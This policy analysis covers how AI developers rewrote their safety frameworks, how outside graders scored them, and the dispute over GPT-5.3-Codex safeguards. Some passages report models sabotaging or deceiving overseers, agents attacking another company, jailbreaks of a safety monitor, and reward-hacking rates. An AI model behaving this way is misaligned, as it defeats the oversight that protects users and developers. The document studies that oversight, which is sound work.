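Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if certain conditions about competitors hold, so the postponement seems to go beyond what the policy requires. It is also the only stoppage in the table that came before training, when a developer loses least by stopping and there is no model yet to escape or be stolen.

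Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considered a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argued for slowing down enough to develop AI safely, and proposed that laws include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI has also called for common rules. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company acknowledged that its September pause hurt it competitively and argued that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind.

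### Anthropic rewrites its promises

A developer can also reopen a decision by changing the rules for making it. Anthropic did this on 14 May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its level 3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Staff had apparently disagreed about what the earlier wording required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, while others assumed a lower standard. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, thought the stricter standard was unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but a company that can't meet a standard before a launch can also postpone the launch, or release the model and admit the failure. Anthropic changed the wording before the launch, which let it report that it complied.

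Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. It removed Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

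Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they could not establish that it was high either, and a company that was unsure itself could not persuade others to act.
- Governments had moved slowly and had begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND has described its highest standard for protecting weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

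Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Instead, it published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are not hard commitments but against which it publicly grades itself.

Anthropic's own account of what worked under the old policy complicates this argument. The company said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and it found the level 3 safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost. Those successes came from a requirement it had to meet before launching certain models. A public goal may create some of the same pressure, but a company can miss the goal and still launch.

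Karnofsky defended the change more bluntly than the company did. In a passage that GovAI quotes, he called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version. He had helped develop the original idea in 2023. In his view, its main aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might adopt, and to build a shared understanding of the risks, and a long voluntary pause was never one of them.

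In his account, the level 3 requirements worked because they were achievable. Many teams had to cooperate to run the classifiers, keep them fast and deal with customers who found them annoying, and a common target got them to do it. The level 4 requirements were too far out of reach to do the same. Protecting the weights from state hackers within about two years would have meant stopping development, perhaps for years, or limiting the models' use so severely that the effect was similar. Staff could pursue projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the threshold was far away.

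Karnofsky also thought that one company pausing alone would achieve little while the evidence remained ambiguous, because outsiders would probably see the pause as a false alarm. A rigid promise can lead a company to put effort in the wrong place. Anthropic worked hard to prevent theft of its model weights, and Karnofsky worried that this had led it to neglect less glamorous security work. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

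That last point is the best argument for the new policy, and the November determination gives it some support. Just before selling shares to the public, when many companies would have preferred to say nothing, Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious threshold. It might have been more reluctant to announce this if doing so had obliged it to stop. But companies also have to disclose material risks in a prospectus, so the policy may not be the only reason for the announcement.

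Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause just as the promise was becoming likely to matter. GovAI reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments because the company had let them believe the pause was binding. The promise had always been conditional, since the old policy made an exception for less careful competitors, but Anthropic had not corrected the impression. GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning but thought the company could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals. It could have set minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its Roadmap, or required board approval to release models above a certain level of ability. Under the new policy, Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

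The pauses later in 2026 weaken one version of Anthropic's case. OpenAI stopped major training work twice while its rivals carried on, and Anthropic postponed its next model, so a leading company can evidently withstand a pause of some weeks. But neither stopped for the years that Karnofsky had in mind. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause briefly and explain itself whenever a safeguard failed, even if it gave up an open-ended promise to wait until the risk was acceptable.

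### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework for the first time in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI" (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). Independent commentary on the revision found that its structure made more sense, but criticized it as underspecified because it did not state how confident the company had to be in its safeguards.

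Sixteen months later, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. It promised to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. OpenAI has also reportedly disbanded its preparedness team. If so, it needs to explain who now does the work the framework depends on, because a threshold has little effect unless somebody has the time and authority to test whether a model has reached it.

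OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework. In its account of 18 November, it described safety cases, a ban on live internet access during training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but it did not present them as a new framework. The same account said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, while the April 2025 framework gives that group a more definite role. Until OpenAI publishes a replacement, readers can't tell which of the new practices are requirements, or whether the old rules still apply where the two differ.

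### Learning or retreat

Every company that rewrote its rules in the cases described here said it did so because it had learned something. Outsiders can test that explanation by checking when the company made the change, whether the new rules are stricter or looser, what evidence the company gave, and whether it listed the commitments it dropped.

The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 change is the most suspicious, because it came eight days before the standard first applied. The timing of version 3.0 is also awkward, because Anthropic published it on the day it began using Mythos Preview widely inside the company. That doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy for the model, and Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year. But Anthropic had also just reported that its older threshold for automated research was becoming difficult to rule out. OpenAI's 2025 revision came three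 months before it first treated a model as High in biology. The timing of its 2026 rewrite is less suspicious, because the rewrite began after a failure, when OpenAI had already slowed its own work.

The May 2025 change only loosened a requirement. Version 3.0 loosened what Anthropic must do about future dangers, but kept its existing safeguards and required it to publish more. OpenAI's 2025 revision added misaligned models inside the company to the risks it covers and dropped persuasion. Almost all the practices OpenAI has announced since July 2026 are stricter than its earlier ones.

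Evidence is more convincing if it could have led the company to a different conclusion. The biology tests and laboratory trial that Anthropic describes could have given a clear answer, so they are good evidence for its claim that thresholds are ambiguous. They don't show how to respond to that ambiguity, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could just as reasonably promise more caution as less. OpenAI's evidence for wider monitoring is stronger, because its agents had attacked another company through a gap in the old arrangements.

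A list of dropped commitments is the easiest of these to check. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 described the new structure at length but didn't mention that the company had given up a promise to pause. Readers had to learn that from Karnofsky or by comparing the old and new policies. The new policy also no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the old one had kept under assessment, and GovAI found no explanation for the omission. Six weeks after publishing the policy, Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general sale because of its cyber abilities.

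Anthropic has kept better records since. Its August Risk Report has a section on changes to the policy, including changes to its thresholds and its rules on redaction. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic reported completing it on 6 October, almost three months early. Readers can use the original wording to check that the company did not lower the target, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met it.

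By these tests, the May 2025 change looks like a retreat. Version 3.0 reflects a real lesson about thresholds, but it weakens an obligation more than that lesson required. OpenAI seems so far to have learned from the Hugging Face attack, but most of its response exists only in blog posts, which a company can quietly stop following. When the new framework appears, readers can check whether it requires the ban on live internet access, the monitoring and the reviews, and whether OpenAI lists what it has removed from the old one.

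## What outside assessments have found

Most outside evidence about these frameworks concerns the quality of the documents, because anyone can read them. Checking whether a company follows its framework takes information that companies mostly keep private, and nobody has yet found a good way to measure how the frameworks affect harm. Each question needs its own evidence, because a company can write a good framework and ignore it, or follow one faithfully without preventing any harm.

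### Grading the documents

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria for judging safety frameworks when only four companies had published one.

| Criterion | What graders ask |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
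| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? |
| Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

Graders give each criterion a letter, using 21 indicators as a guide. An A means that further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues wanted the grades to reflect more than current best practice. They suggested that the ideal framework might rule out training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. If so, a company could adopt everything experts now recommend and still deserve a low grade for credibility.

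Outside researchers could grade policies through a survey or a Delphi study, in which they grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then grade again. An auditor could instead examine confidential documents and talk to key staff. An audit would be far better for grading compliance and empowerment, because outsiders can't tell from a published policy whether the staff who carry it out can delay a launch. Alaga and colleagues illustrated the rubric with sample grades but did not apply it to real companies. They also warned that graders might score inconsistently, and that the rubric doesn't weight the criteria although some probably matter more than others.

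In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, scored the twelve published company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept for each danger, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 25% if it covers it partially, and 75% if it covers it in substantial detail. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

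| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
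| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, which industries with decades of accidents behind them took a long time to reach. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already written. The median company, which scores 18%, could reach 54% by copying the best provision for each criterion from among the twelve frameworks.

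None of the twelve companies had a real process for discovering kinds of danger it wasn't already tracking, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Seven had no role for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. A company's overall score can mislead. For example, xAI's framework was one of only two with concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, but it included very little on what the company would do about them.

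In this study, Stelling and colleagues gave a framework credit for containing a provision, whatever its quality. A company that sets a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model can still score well for having a threshold. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them, but it would have been better for someone else to score that framework. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the version that replaced it in February 2026.

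### How much the scores depend on the grader

The four areas in the table count equally. Doubling the weight of treating risks would put Google DeepMind (21.8%) ahead of Meta (21.0%), and doubling the weight of analysing risks would put OpenAI (32.2%) ahead of Anthropic (31.6%). So the gap between the top two companies and the rest is much more reliable than the order within either of these pairs.

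A company's score can also change because an assessment covers different material. SaferAI reported in 2025 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in its first ratings, in October 2024. According to Stelling and colleagues, those first ratings covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research, whereas their own assessment covered only the frameworks. If SaferAI's 2025 ratings were also narrower, the scores may have fallen partly because the ratings left out work the companies were still doing.

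The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

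| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for frameworks, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The institute noted that the Chinese companies had published no frameworks of their own, so their ratings largely reflected the rules they operate under.

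The overall grade is a poor guide to how a company decides on a release, since it also covers matters such as watermarking, user privacy and military contracts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the grade does not certify that a model is safe. A small difference in score can also change the headline. Anthropic's score of 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B−, which would have made the claim that "nobody got above a C+" false.

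Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but they are not independent. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the scoring. The two assessments disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Another project, AI Lab Watch, disagrees with SaferAI even more sharply, and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explained that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Graders who also count research and system cards rate Google DeepMind higher. Someone choosing between the two rankings has to decide whether a company's promises or its record of safety research better predicts what it will do.

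Trends over time are even harder to interpret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose about their models. Its average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). But the 2025 edition added new indicators and new companies, including xAI, which scored 14, so the fall doesn't show that any particular company became more secretive. A high score also doesn't mean that a company has promised to withhold a dangerous model. IBM scored highest, at 95, but METR did not count it among the twelve companies with a frontier safety framework.

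SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers agreed more in their criticisms than in their rankings. Both criticized thresholds that nobody can measure, promises that had weakened over time, and the lack of anyone independent who could stop a release. The institute recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and it found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

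The companies have answered the graders mainly by supplying information. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed the institute's survey, but xAI, for the first time, did not. The companies generally defend flexible wording by saying that precise rules go out of date. That is a reasonable answer to complaints about capability thresholds, because the science of testing is immature. It doesn't explain why they lack an internal auditor or a senior risk officer, which other industries have had for decades. Governance was also the area where companies could gain most by copying one another.

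### Whether companies keep their promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reported that reviewers saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what the companies do. But the reviewers could not inspect the companies, so they could judge practice only from public information. The most definite findings therefore concern promises that outsiders can check, such as a promise to publish something.

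Six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a framework had not done so by late 2025. xAI published one that promised to share test results, but Stelling and colleagues noted that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. They also found that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. xAI may have had other reasons for removing them, but someone who read only the final version would not know that a model had already exceeded thresholds xAI had once proposed.

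Companies can also report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully complied with its policy, including by completing a set of evaluations three days late. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' governance documents, lists the disclosure as a record of specific procedural gaps. The delay probably had little effect on safety. Anthropic could say exactly how late it was because its policy had set a deadline, which a promise to test "as appropriate" would not have done. But outsiders cannot know whether a company has disclosed all its lapses.

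### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as having High cybersecurity capability. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore California's AI safety law, SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that the High rating required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

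OpenAI answered that the group had misread the rule, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed.

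OpenAI's defence is weak even if its account of what it meant is true. It published the narrower reading on the day it released the model, so nobody outside could question it before the release. It also conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. It applied the High safeguards in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model needed them, but it took the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason to go ahead without further safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have needed those safeguards even under its own reading.

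If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI comes close to conceding the breach in its system card. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only by reviewing it afterwards. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, but thought the monitoring suggested the model had little tendency towards misalignment.

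California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time, and the suit he brought in November rests on other laws. It is therefore unclear how a court would treat an ambiguous framework under SB 53. If ambiguity is a good defence, vague frameworks will carry less legal risk than precise ones, and the law will encourage the vagueness that graders criticise.

The system card also shows how hard it is to check a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Outside red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the model's monitors and found six universal jailbreaks, methods that worked on every forbidden request in the test. In a separate exercise, red-teamers confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something and didn't. AISI developed a jailbreak in about ten hours that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when it could try each request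 up to 200 times.

OpenAI decided these findings did not justify delaying the release. It argued that the monitor was only one layer, that such jailbreaks were hard to find, and that it could detect and ban people who used them. This argument is plausible for someone who needs 200 attempts, since repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice. But AISI's ten hours are a better guide to a skilled attacker than the average of 230, and OpenAI itself observed that more skilled red-teamers succeeded faster. Without a published minimum, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards passed.

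### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence about the quality of a developer's reasoning, because METR saw material that other outsiders could not. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model deliberately undermines the people using it (METR, 2025). Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, then answered requests for further evidence in writing and in conversation. The exchange led to several revisions of both documents, and METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

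The following March, METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and its updated review reached the same verdict.

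The finding is serious because Anthropic's current policy relies on arguments where the old one relied on fixed safeguards. It doesn't mean that the risk was high, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. The finding is also the clearest case of an outside reviewer rejecting a developer's main safety claim in a particular area after seeing private evidence. METR's later criticism of the August report, by contrast, concerned a public version that understated how fast Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

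None of these reviews checked whether Anthropic had followed its policy step by step. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by GovAI, sets out six decisions a company would have to make about such a check: who does the review, what information the reviewer can use, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect development and deployment, and when to hold the review. It gives options for each, from minimal to comprehensive. According to the paper, reviews cost money, can expose confidential information and may damage a company's reputation, but practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

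Anthropic has promised a procedural review of this kind about once a year, but no developer appears to have published a completed one. For most promises in most frameworks, there is therefore no independent evidence of whether the company kept them.

### Why the effect on harm is so hard to measure

The frameworks are meant to prevent very rare events. OpenAI set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get enough attention. A few years without such an event provide almost no evidence that a framework works.

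Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year without frameworks and that working frameworks would halve it to 2.5%. The probability of three years without a catastrophe is then 86% if frameworks do nothing (0.95³) and 93% if they work (0.975³). Someone who started out 50% confident that frameworks work should be only 52% confident after those three years. A record without a catastrophe would have to last about 115 years to be 20 times as likely with working frameworks as with useless ones.

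Researchers have no comparison group for testing whether frameworks reduce harm, because they can't run the same company both with and without one. Companies with detailed frameworks tend to have more money, more safety staff and more capable models, and they face different laws. Any of these differences could be the reason if their models cause less harm, and the models' greater capability may be the reason if they cause more.

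Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has a tracker that compares how different developers' models behave, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
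| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two companies with the highest framework scores did best, as one would expect if frameworks improved behaviour. But Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 models came first on another test, which measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads. Attackers succeeded only 2.3% to 2.5% of the time. Google DeepMind therefore had one of the best results and one of the worst, which suggests that the results depend more on how it trained each model than on its framework. Neither test measures harm. An obedient model might help someone build a weapon even if one that cheats on programming tasks never does. The tracker's more relevant finding is that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

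Comparing strict developers with lax ones can also overstate how much harm a framework prevents, because some misuse moves to other models. Suppose 100 people a month try to misuse a strict developer's model, and new filters drive 60 of them away. If 50 of those switch to a rival with weaker filters, attempts to misuse the strict developer's model fall by 60%, but total attempts fall by only 10%.

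Reports on misuse have a different weakness, which is that the number of cases doesn't show whether misuse is rising or falling. OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of malicious users it has stopped, which the Future of Life Institute counted in its favour. These accounts show that the company's monitoring catches some people and what those people were trying to do. But if a developer catches 50 of 100 malicious users one year and 80 of 90 the next, its reported cases rise by 60%, although the number who escape detection falls from 50 to 10. A low count can also mean that the developer hardly looks for misuse.

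Companies keep secret much of the evidence that might help outside assessors. The institute couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this information, and it had to assume that their official reports were true. METR's 2025 review shows that companies can have good reasons for redactions, but people who see only the redacted version still can't check the argument.

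Researchers could more realistically study a framework's intermediate effects than whether it prevents a catastrophe. They can check whether the framework led a developer to introduce a safeguard sooner, which is the first goal Karnofsky lists in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and whether that safeguard stopped dangerous answers. Anthropic credits its policy with better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which is evidence on the first question, but only from the company itself.

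Anthropic may have accidentally created a useful comparison when it left its bioweapon filters off for contractors. If it kept the exchanges, an independent reviewer could run the filters over them and have experts examine a sample of what the filters would have blocked. This would show how many dangerous answers the filters would have kept from contractors, but not how often the public asks for such answers or what anyone would have done with them.
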